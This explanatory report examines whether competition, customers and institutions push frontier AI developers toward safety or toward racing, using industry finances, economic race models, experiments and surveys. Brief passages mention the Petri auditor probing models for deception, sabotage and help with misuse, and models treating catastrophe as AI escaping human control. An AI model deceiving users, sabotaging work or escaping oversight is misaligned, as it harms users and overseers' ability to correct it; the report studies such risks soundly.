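# Do market and institutional incentives push AI development toward safety, or toward secrecy, racing and lock-in?

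## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Like other companies, they answer to customers, investors, staff, courts and governments, each of which can make a careful developer richer or poorer than a careless one. People who study or run the industry disagree about whether these pressures favor careful developers on balance. Some hold that customers and institutions reward safe AI systems, much as they reward safe cars. Others hold that they reward speed and secrecy, which leads developers to release systems before anyone can control them and to make choices that are hard to undo. A legislator who accepts the first view can leave much to buyers and courts, while on the second view developers' voluntary good conduct will decline as competition grows.

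The best-known frontier developers are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceX, whose AI division (xAI until recently) makes Grok. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offer price implied a value of about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, or $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted count, which adds the shares that options and similar claims could create. It also puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion and its commitments to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, at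 about $895 billion. Of that sum, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. A late product would therefore hurt the company, although it also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in the same month, according to one unnamed source in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Its sales ran at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no faster than two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Shareholders have begun to question what that spending will return. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026)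 notes that the four companies lost $900 billion of market value in one day after they published their third-quarter results.

### The two claims

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the case that safety pays, starting from ordinary product markets. If buyers can learn how safe a product is, either before they buy or from the harm it later does, they will refuse a dangerous version or pay less for it. Its maker loses reputation, then faces lawsuits and heavier regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has selfish reasons to spend on safety. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, add that managers and staff also care what their products do to people, and that such motives rarely push against safety.

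Several writers apply this reasoning to AI. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, says in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* that "No one says, 'We want a less safe product'", and she compares her company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* says the company's emphasis on safety has helped it win over big business. The forum post *Why AI safety should be for profit* puts less weight on good intentions and lists lawsuits, fines, the need to keep talented staff and investors' nervousness as the things that move companies.

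The claim that incentives push AI development toward safety is strongest where a product cannot be sold until it is safe. A drug maker, for example, cannot sell a drug without a licence, however quickly it develops one. *Want to win the AGI race*, an essay on the contest to build AI that matches people across most mental work, suggests that AI developers could face a similar limit even without a licensing body. They might be unable to deploy a system until they can *align* it, meaning make it pursue the aims people intended. If competition for customers, staff and reputation also leads rivals to copy one developer's good practice, the result is a *race to the top*. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, thinks competition already works in this direction, because the pressure to release new models gave developers a reason to build better tools for checking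 them.

People who hold the opposing view accept much of this, but add that care takes time and that much of the harm falls on third parties. Testing, data curation and safety research all use money and people that could have gone into a faster launch. The company that launches first may win customers who then find it hard to switch, and may secure scarce chips and researchers before its competitors. Each month of testing can put those advantages at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers who delay a release for more tests risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. According to the same report, companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The result would be *premature release*, meaning deployment earlier than anyone who counted the harm to everyone would choose.

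Economists have built formal models of this contest, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces back to work on patent races. In one model, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each added firm makes the others shift resources from safety to speed. People inside the industry give similar accounts from experience. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* describes Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and most costly stage of making a large model. Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, worried while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

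The pessimistic claim holds only if arriving first brings a real advantage, as Askell and colleagues concede. In many markets latecomers do better, because they can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they know more about what customers want and what regulators will demand. If a developer loses little by coming second, it has little reason to cut its testing short.

### Five terms

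An *incentive* is a gain or loss that a choice brings to whoever makes it, regardless of their motives. A landlord who pays the heating bill saves money on heating by insulating the roof. If the tenant pays the bill, the landlord pays for the insulation but the tenant gets the savings, however kind the landlord is.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. For example, noise from a bar at two in the morning disturbs neighbours who buy nothing there.

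*Race dynamics* exist when each developer moves faster or spends less on safety because it expects its rivals to do so. Haste alone is poor evidence of a race, because a developer may hurry for other reasons. For example, riders for two pizza shops might run red lights because each shop fears the other will deliver sooner. But if the riders would do this even if their shop had no rival, an agreement between the shops to slow down would not solve the problem.

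*Opacity* here means either that outsiders cannot learn what a developer does (corporate opacity) or that people cannot follow how a model reaches its output (technical opacity). Both can occur together. A disclosure law would make developers reveal what they do, but it would not make their models easier to understand.

*Lock-in* is a state in which an earlier choice persists because leaving it has become too difficult or expensive, even if a better option exists. For example, someone with fifteen years of family photographs in one company's online storage might keep them there even after the service becomes slow and expensive.

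### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "safety" for both buyer-visible safety and the prevention of third-party harm. *Buyer-visible safety* is safety that the paying customer can observe and benefit from, such as a system that follows instructions reliably. *Third-party harm* is damage to people who neither bought nor built the system. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brake calipers. A brake failure could have injured the people in the car or a pedestrian. The interests of drivers and pedestrians mostly coincide here, because drivers pay for good brakes to protect themselves and pedestrians benefit without paying.

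AI products often lack that overlap. When a court system buys software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, the errors fall on defendants, who had no say in the purchase. The interests of customers and the people affected can even be opposed. A model that follows instructions reliably is a better product for every customer, including one who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers. That customer has no reason to complain about the model's quality, and the hospital, which does, isn't paying for it.

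*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the buyer's side mathematically. One company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money, and each further batch of training data prevents fewer accidents than the one before.

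In this model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the rest. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy's result is theoretical and covers minor errors, not catastrophes. So even in the case most favourable to the optimists, the business that deploys a model may be rewarded more fully for safety than the developer that trained it.

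Both claims can therefore be true, the first about safety that buyers can see and the second about harm to third parties. A developer may compete hard to stop its model from inventing legal advice, yet neglect what a thief could do with the same model. The two categories overlap somewhat, because a disaster large enough to hit everyone would also hit the developer and its customers, which gives them some reason to prevent it. Askell and colleagues doubt that this reason is strong enough, because a company cannot pay out more than it has and so may give too little weight to losses beyond that point.

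### Four questions to ask of any case

1. Who bears the harm?
2. Who can observe the safety?
3. What happens to the developer that spends more on it?
4. Can anyone reverse the choice later?

The table puts them to two cases: the travel agency's chatbot, and a model that its developer publishes for anyone to download.

| Question | A travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice | A downloadable model helps a stranger attack a hospital |
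|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | The agency and its customers | Patients and staff, who never dealt with the developer |
| Who can observe the safety? | The agency, in daily use | The developer, in part, through its own tests; the hospital only after the attack |
| What happens to the developer that spends more? | It can charge more or keep the account | It releases later, and few customers pay for the difference |
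| Can anyone reverse the choice? | Yes, the agency switches the chatbot off | Hardly, since copies remain on other people's machines |

Real cases seldom fit this neatly, most often because safety is hard to observe. Most buyers of AI cannot inspect it, just as airline passengers cannot inspect the software that helps fly the plane. Askell and colleagues point out that developers may have the same problem, because neural networks, the mathematical structures inside AI models, are hard to interpret. A developer that overestimates how safe its system is will spend too little on safety even if every incentive is right. Regulators who cannot measure the risk may as easily be too strict as too lax.

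A careful developer loses ground if its rivals carry on as before. But research described by UChicago News finds that a company that can convincingly commit to a slower pace may lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Law can also change the outcome. Askell and colleagues note that drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety, though they too profit from reaching the market early. The most plausible explanation, they think, is that regulation, liability and market pressure make these companies bear more of the cost of failure, which raises the minimum standard of safety for all of them.

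How far anyone can safely rely on trial and error depends on how reversible the mistakes are. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies find safety by searching for it, and that each mistake they correct makes the next one easier to correct. This argument is good when errors can be corrected, but much weaker when the first serious failure does permanent damage. The same objection then applies to relying on customers and courts, since both mostly act after the harm has occurred.

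### Three errors in judging

Stated motives are not a reliable guide to incentives. Executives who ask for regulation may be public-spirited, but they may also want a rule that binds their rivals so that they can slow down without losing ground. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of the Chicago researchers, warns against reading such appeals only as restraint. A company's legal form needs the same caution. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a public purpose. That describes what its directors must weigh, but how a delay would affect Anthropic's revenue has to be checked separately. Assuming that companies care only about profit is no safer. Askell and colleagues analyse companies as pure profit-seekers only as a kind of worst case; they do not believe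 the picture, and they fear that treating companies this way can help make it true. Coxon's resignation shows a motive outweighing an incentive, but it does not show which way the incentive pushed the colleagues who stayed.

A tally of the AI incidents of 2026 would record failures of care but miss the cases where a developer held back, because accidents make news and quietly postponed releases usually do not. For example, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such cases should be counted, though not taken at face value, because developers choose which of their delays to publicise. A delay is better evidence of care if the developer lost something by it and an outsider can confirm the reason.

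To judge whether competition makes AI safer, we need to know what developers would have done without it. Rinehart's evidence that competition improves alignment comes largely from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw out deception, sabotage or help with misuse in realistic conversations, which a second model then scores. Misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, but Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether". These results do not show that competition caused the improvement. A developer with no rivals would also want a model that does not deceive its customers, and Askell and colleagues expect even a company certain of finishing first to invest in safety to the extent that buyers, courts and regulators reward it. xAI faced much the same competition as the other three and did not improve as they did, so competition cannot be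 the whole explanation. A better test would compare one developer before and after a strong rival appears, or two developers under different pressure. Critics who say competition harms safety need the same comparison, because a developer that shortens its testing in the week of a rival's launch may have planned the shorter schedule months earlier.

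## How to work out when racing pays

A developer that moves staff and computing power from safety to speed improves its chance of coming first but also makes its system more likely to fail. Racing benefits that developer if the better chance is worth more to it than the added risk, however much a failure would harm other people. The small model below, made for this report, shows what this depends on. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe real companies.

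### A small model of a race

Suppose that n firms compete to build a powerful AI system. Each firm puts a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, under these rules:

- A firm's chance of winning is its share of everything the firms together put into speed.
- The winner's system fails with probability s, so a winner that put 30% of its resources into speed has a 30% chance of failure.
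- A system that works earns the winner 1 and the other firms nothing.
- A system that fails earns nothing and costs every firm L, including those that lost the race.

When two firms each put 10% into speed and L is zero, each wins half the time with a system that works 90% of the time, so each expects to earn 0.45. If one moves to 20%, it wins two times in three and expects 0.53, while its rival drops to 0.30. The rival then has a reason to speed up as well. Once both have reached a third, neither can gain by changing its share alone, but each expects only 0.33, less than the 0.45 each would expect if both returned to 10%.

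The same reasoning works for any number of firms. Let one firm choose a share x while each of the others chooses t. Its expected payoff is the chance that it wins with a working system, minus L times the chance that the winning system fails, whoever built it:

payoff = [x(1 − x) − L(x² + (n − 1)t²)] / [x + (n − 1)t]

At the firm's best choice of x, a small change no longer raises the payoff, so the derivative with respect to x is zero. The firms are all alike, so there should be a share s that is best for each firm when all the others choose it too. Economists call this a symmetric equilibrium. Setting the derivative to zero and then putting x = t = s gives

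n(1 − 2s − 2Ls) = 1 − s − nLs

and therefore

s = (n − 1) / (2n − 1 + nL)

All firms choose the same s, so it is also the probability that the winning system fails.

| Number of firms | Failure risk, L = 0 | Failure risk, L = 1 | Each firm's expected payoff, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 43% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | −0.14 |

Each extra rival makes the race more dangerous, but by less than the one before. With five firms, raising L from 0 to 1 (which a liability law might do) lowers the risk from 44% to 29%. Removing three of the five firms instead lowers it only to 33%.

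The last column shows that firms may race even when they expect to lose by it. With five firms and L at 1, each expects to lose 0.14. A firm that put nothing into speed could not win but would still suffer if the winner's system failed, so it would expect to lose 0.29. Each firm therefore does better by racing than by slowing down alone, but would do better still if everyone slowed down. Executives who keep racing while saying they would like the whole industry to slow down may therefore be sincere.

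The model assumes that delay itself does no harm, so a firm with no rival would put almost nothing into speed, even if it finished decades later. In reality, developers have bills to pay, and people who would benefit from the technology lose something by waiting. The model can therefore show how competition draws resources away from safety, but not how fast AI development should go. It also leaves out the choice of when to release a finished system, which Choi, Jeon and Menicucci model separately.

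### What more rivals do

The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It assumes that the first advanced AI will be powerful enough to transform the world, so each team wants to finish first and will skimp on safety if that helps. The paper then works out the levels of precaution at which no team would gain by changing its own.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger of a disaster. A team that would be almost as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own has little reason to take risks to win. Both effects are stronger when winning depends more on risk-taking than on skill. If the most skilled team will probably win anyway, the others gain little by cutting corners.

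*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the Chicago research that UChicago News described, reaches a similar result about the number of firms. It studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift towards speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

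Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find a critical market size above which firms still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. The small model has a similar cutoff. When L is 1, firms expect a loss if there are more than three of them.

The critical size matters for policies that limit or subsidise computing power. In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. A limit on chips could therefore lower the risk in one market and raise it in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances, so a legislator would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size.

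### Why close races are more dangerous

How close a firm's rivals are matters more than how many it has. The competitive pressure on a firm is how much a little more investment would raise its chance of winning if its rivals' investment stayed the same. There is no pressure when winning is pure luck, because investment doesn't change the odds. Pressure is also low when one firm is so far ahead that neither it nor its rivals could change the result by spending more. It can be very high when firms are level and investment reliably produces progress.

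Suppose the small model has two firms, L is zero, and the leader's spending on speed is almost eleven times as effective as the follower's, perhaps because it has better chips. If each firm still spent a third of its resources on speed, spending one more percentage point would raise its chance of winning by about a quarter of a point, compared with three quarters of a point in an even race.

The leader responds by cutting its speed share to 17%, and it still wins four times in five. The follower raises its share to 44%, because a firm with a small chance of winning gains proportionally more from extra effort. The overall risk of failure is 22%, compared with 33% in the even race. The follower is more reckless than the leader, but it seldom wins. If the follower catches up, it becomes more careful, but the overall risk rises because the leader becomes less cautious to stay competitive.

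Pressure may also explain why Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. A team that learns a rival is just behind it has more reason to cut its precautions, while a team that learns it is far ahead is under less pressure to do so. The effect of information in a particular race therefore depends on what the teams learn.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. They point out that firms in earlier models, such as Armstrong's, choose once and for all, whereas the two firms in their model can change speed at any time and see what the other has built. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above, there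 is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

The alternative to racing in this model is *pacing*, or slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both race at top speed, and that the safety threshold rises at half that speed. If the firms keep level with the threshold, their profits grow by only 5% a year. Pacing is still worth more to both firms if the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant disaster risk of at least 5% a year. But a firm that sped up alone would raise its profit growth by more than five percentage points, because its rival would not be advancing as fast. The firms may therefore end up racing even if they agree that pacing is better.

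Fudenberg and Koh find three outcomes, depending on the level of danger:

- When the danger is low, the firms race.
- When it is moderate, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- When it is high, pacing can last and constant racing cannot.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster or when firms care more about future profits. But a race is still possible even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

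A firm that breaks away from pacing gains only until its rival notices and catches up, and the prospect of renewed racing can help deter both firms from breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal systems stay invisible until deployment. The longer a system stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break away.

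Knowing about rivals can therefore make developers more reckless in a single decision but safer when they interact repeatedly. The repeated case is closer to the situation of frontier developers, who adjust their plans all the time, but they do not see each other's unreleased systems. It is also hard for anyone else to judge how close a race is, because published test scores compare released models, and a developer that looks level with its rivals may have a much stronger system in-house.

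### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In the small model, a larger L makes firms more careful. With two firms and L at 10, the failure risk is only 4%. If the same held outside the model, the threat of an enormous catastrophe might be enough to stop the race by itself.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe would not deter players from racing. He models two players who are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes almost the whole prize. Each player expects its rival to deploy if it waits, and it would suffer just as much if the rival's system caused a catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out of the decision. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

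The two models differ on whether one firm's caution makes everyone safer. In the small model it does, because a careful winner is less likely to build a system that fails. In Tan's model it doesn't, because if one firm doesn't create the danger, its rival will. Which model is closer to the truth depends on the case. A delay by the leader protects people only briefly if a rival a few weeks behind has a similar system with similar faults, but it is valuable if the leader's tests would find a fault that rivals could then avoid too.

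Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, which is a strong assumption given the advantages of latecomers that Askell and colleagues describe. The incentive to race also depends on whether the race has already begun. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide before the race starts whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first.

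### How strong each motive is

Developers have reasons to hurry besides competition, such as wanting revenue sooner. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate these reasons from competition and measure each one. He models three developers during a "takeoff" period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power goes to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three.

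Gan asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. A racing developer accepts the delay only if it lowers this sum by at least 8.3 percentage points, which Gan divides into three parts:

- 0.25 points because money now is worth more than money later, at a discount rate of 3% a year.
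- 0.5 points because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which is the externality.
- 7.5 points because a later arrival reduces its chance of winning the leading position in the market, which Gan calls the contest.

A common rule that slowed all three would leave each one's chance of winning unchanged and would take the whole hazard into account. Only the first 0.25 points would remain. In Gan's main scenario, racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they finish in 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

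These are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made for a worked example. Gan set the size of the contest by assumption rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that choice. As he acknowledges, its size therefore includes whatever the other two motives don't explain.

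One way to check whether the result is plausible is to ask how much a lead is worth. Gan's fitted number implies that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. If the contest is half as sensitive to timing, so that a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 1.6, the share of computing power devoted to capability research falls from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. An investor who thinks customers switch easily to the newest model should therefore expect a weaker race than one who thinks the first winner keeps its customers.

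Gan's estimate of how much the contest contributes depends on which of the two causes he removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is about 91% of the total improvement under the common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for 39% of the total improvement. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same prize.

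If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12%, even the strongest contest doesn't make developers race as fast as Gan assumes. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%, but argues that a model of a full-speed takeoff should use a higher figure than such general estimates.

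The number of developers has a much larger effect here than in the small model. With two racing developers, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the share is 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With four or five, the share is 95%, which is all that remains after a fixed 5% for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. These figures assume that an extra developer adds no risk if research shares stay the same. If each extra developer does add risk of its own, developers may respond to a newcomer by putting a smaller share into research, but the total risk still rises with each addition up to five developers.

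Gan also estimates that if one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That fall is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. This supports the claim that restraint can spread to rivals, but most of the danger remains.

More surprisingly, developers in Gan's model would slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard that its research added. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan also treats catastrophe as AI escaping human control, so he does not count the harm that criminals could do with published methods.

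### What experiments add

The models show what firms would do if they calculated correctly and cared only about their payoffs. Researchers have begun to test how people behave in such a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through an online platform for paid studies, and 340 finished. Each played a company in a technological race against one other participant.

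In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

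Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before they collected data, and neither held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

The payoffs may explain why it made no difference whether the risk was 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice won the whole prize instead of half. That choice carried a 6.7% risk of a setback in the 60% group and a 10% risk in the 90% group, so it was a good gamble in both.

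The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Because the researchers searched for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, a new experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

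The game suggests that people can take risks in a race without being unusually fond of risk, and that they copy an opponent who takes risks. It can't show how often a company would do the same, because the prize was only £2. A company has lawyers, safety staff and billions of dollars at stake, and larger stakes raise both the prize and the loss. The game also had no comparison group without competition, since every participant had a rival. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone else.

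Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, with points in a prompt instead of money. The team included both researchers from the human experiment. They compared 60 records of play per model with 340 from the human players. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Individual humans varied widely, while most of the models kept to a few patterns.

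These figures don't measure how cautious each model is. When Pham and his co-authors told models to play an executive with a high tolerance for risk instead of a low one, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested how well a small model, not among the seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, so a model can evidently give a sensible-looking answer without following the game.

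Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using two small OpenAI models. With three, four and five players, one model chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and the other 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily, but the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these results can't isolate the effect of adding rivals. The prediction that more rivals make a race more dangerous therefore still rests on theory.

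### When safety work also helps a firm win

In all these models, a firm must give up some speed to be safer. This is often true, but safety that buyers can see also makes the product better, so a firm would want to work on it even in a race.

The small model can include this. Suppose that a fraction b of each firm's safety work also counts towards winning. With L at zero, the equilibrium becomes

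s = [n − 1 − nb/(1 − b)] / (2n − 1)

If a fifth of safety work also counts toward winning, the failure risk falls from 33% to 17% with two firms and from 44% to 31% with five. If a third counts, two firms have no reason to divert any effort from safety. For five firms, that threshold is four ninths. When safety work also helps a firm win, more competition does less damage than the earlier table suggests.

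This only works if the safety work that attracts buyers also protects third parties. The small model has one kind of safety and one kind of failure, but real developers can work on the safety that buyers see and neglect harm to others. The models of racing then apply to the neglected work, which brings no sales. A large or growing safety budget is therefore poor evidence against a race, because all of the growth may be in work that customers pay for.

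More productive safety research does not remove the problem either, because firms can use the gains to go faster. Gan considers a 25% rise in the productivity of safety research. At an unchanged pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing developers would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance would fall only to 66%. Requiring developers to put more computing power into safety would also speed up the race. If all three had to put in 25% instead of 5%, they would use all the rest for capability research and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall to 54%.

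A board member or investor who wants to know whether a developer is racing should therefore ask about safety work that customers wouldn't notice, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If the developer cut the time and computing power for this work as its nearest rival caught up, that would be a sign of racing, unless the tests had simply become quicker to run.

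## How to tell whether customers pay for safety

How much safety competition produces depends on which failures customers notice and what they will give up to avoid them.

### The argument that safety sells

A model that has only been pretrained is good at continuing text but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. In 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained with human ratings to follow instructions. People who compared the two models' answers preferred InstructGPT's, even when it was much smaller, so the training that made the model easier to control also made it a better product.

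According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei says that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. A bank, for example, can't let an AI agent move money if the agent sometimes ignores its instructions.

Rinehart claims that competition has improved the tools for checking models, and quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, in support. Leike says that Petri gives developers an imperfect alignment score that they can work to improve. Rinehart leaves open whether testing can keep up as models become more capable.

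Petri tests models for flattery, deception, sabotage and willingness to help with misuse, and customers don't care equally about all of these. A business customer has good reason to avoid a model that sabotages its work, but less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help criminals attack somebody else. If customer demand is driving the improvement, models should improve faster on the failures that hurt customers than on those that hurt only outsiders, a difference that an overall score would hide. Equal progress on both would suggest another cause, such as the values of staff, fear of regulation or a training method that reduces every kind of failure.

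### How to check one failure at a time

1. Name the failure. "Unsafe" can describe a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy or one that helps write malware, and customers may pay to prevent only the first.
2. Ask whether the buyer can see it. Buyers often can't verify quality in advance, so they may learn about a failure only when it happens.
3. Ask who suffers from it.
4. Look for a price difference, lost customers or contract terms that buyers demanded.

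Suppose a company pays for an AI agent to write software, and one task in a hundred leaves a security hole that criminals use to attack other firms. Each failure costs the company $1,000 in repairs and the other firms $50,000. Preventing these failures is worth $10 a task to the company (1% of $1,000) but $510 a task to all the firms combined (1% of $51,000).

The company will pay a supplier $8 a task to prevent the failure, because its own loss would be $10 a task. It will refuse to pay $30, even though prevention at that price would save everyone together $480 more than it costs. It would pay $30 only if it had to cover at least 4% of the other firms' losses, which would add $20 a task to its own $10. A $10 premium for the safer agent would therefore show that customers pay for safety, but it would reflect only 2% of the total harm.

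The evidence in the last step can be misleading. A safer model may cost more because it is also more capable, and customers may leave because of price or speed. Contract terms are usually more specific. For example, a clause that forbids the supplier to store data shows exactly what the buyer wants. But a clause that only settles who pays for an accident may not make accidents less likely.

### What people say they would pay

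*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each respondent was shown six pairs of imaginary subscription plans and could choose one plan from each pair or neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because Zou varied these features independently, the choices could be used to work out how much cheaper a plan with an unwelcome feature would have to be to appeal as much as a plan without it.

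On average, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Avoiding human review was worth $15.24 to them for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

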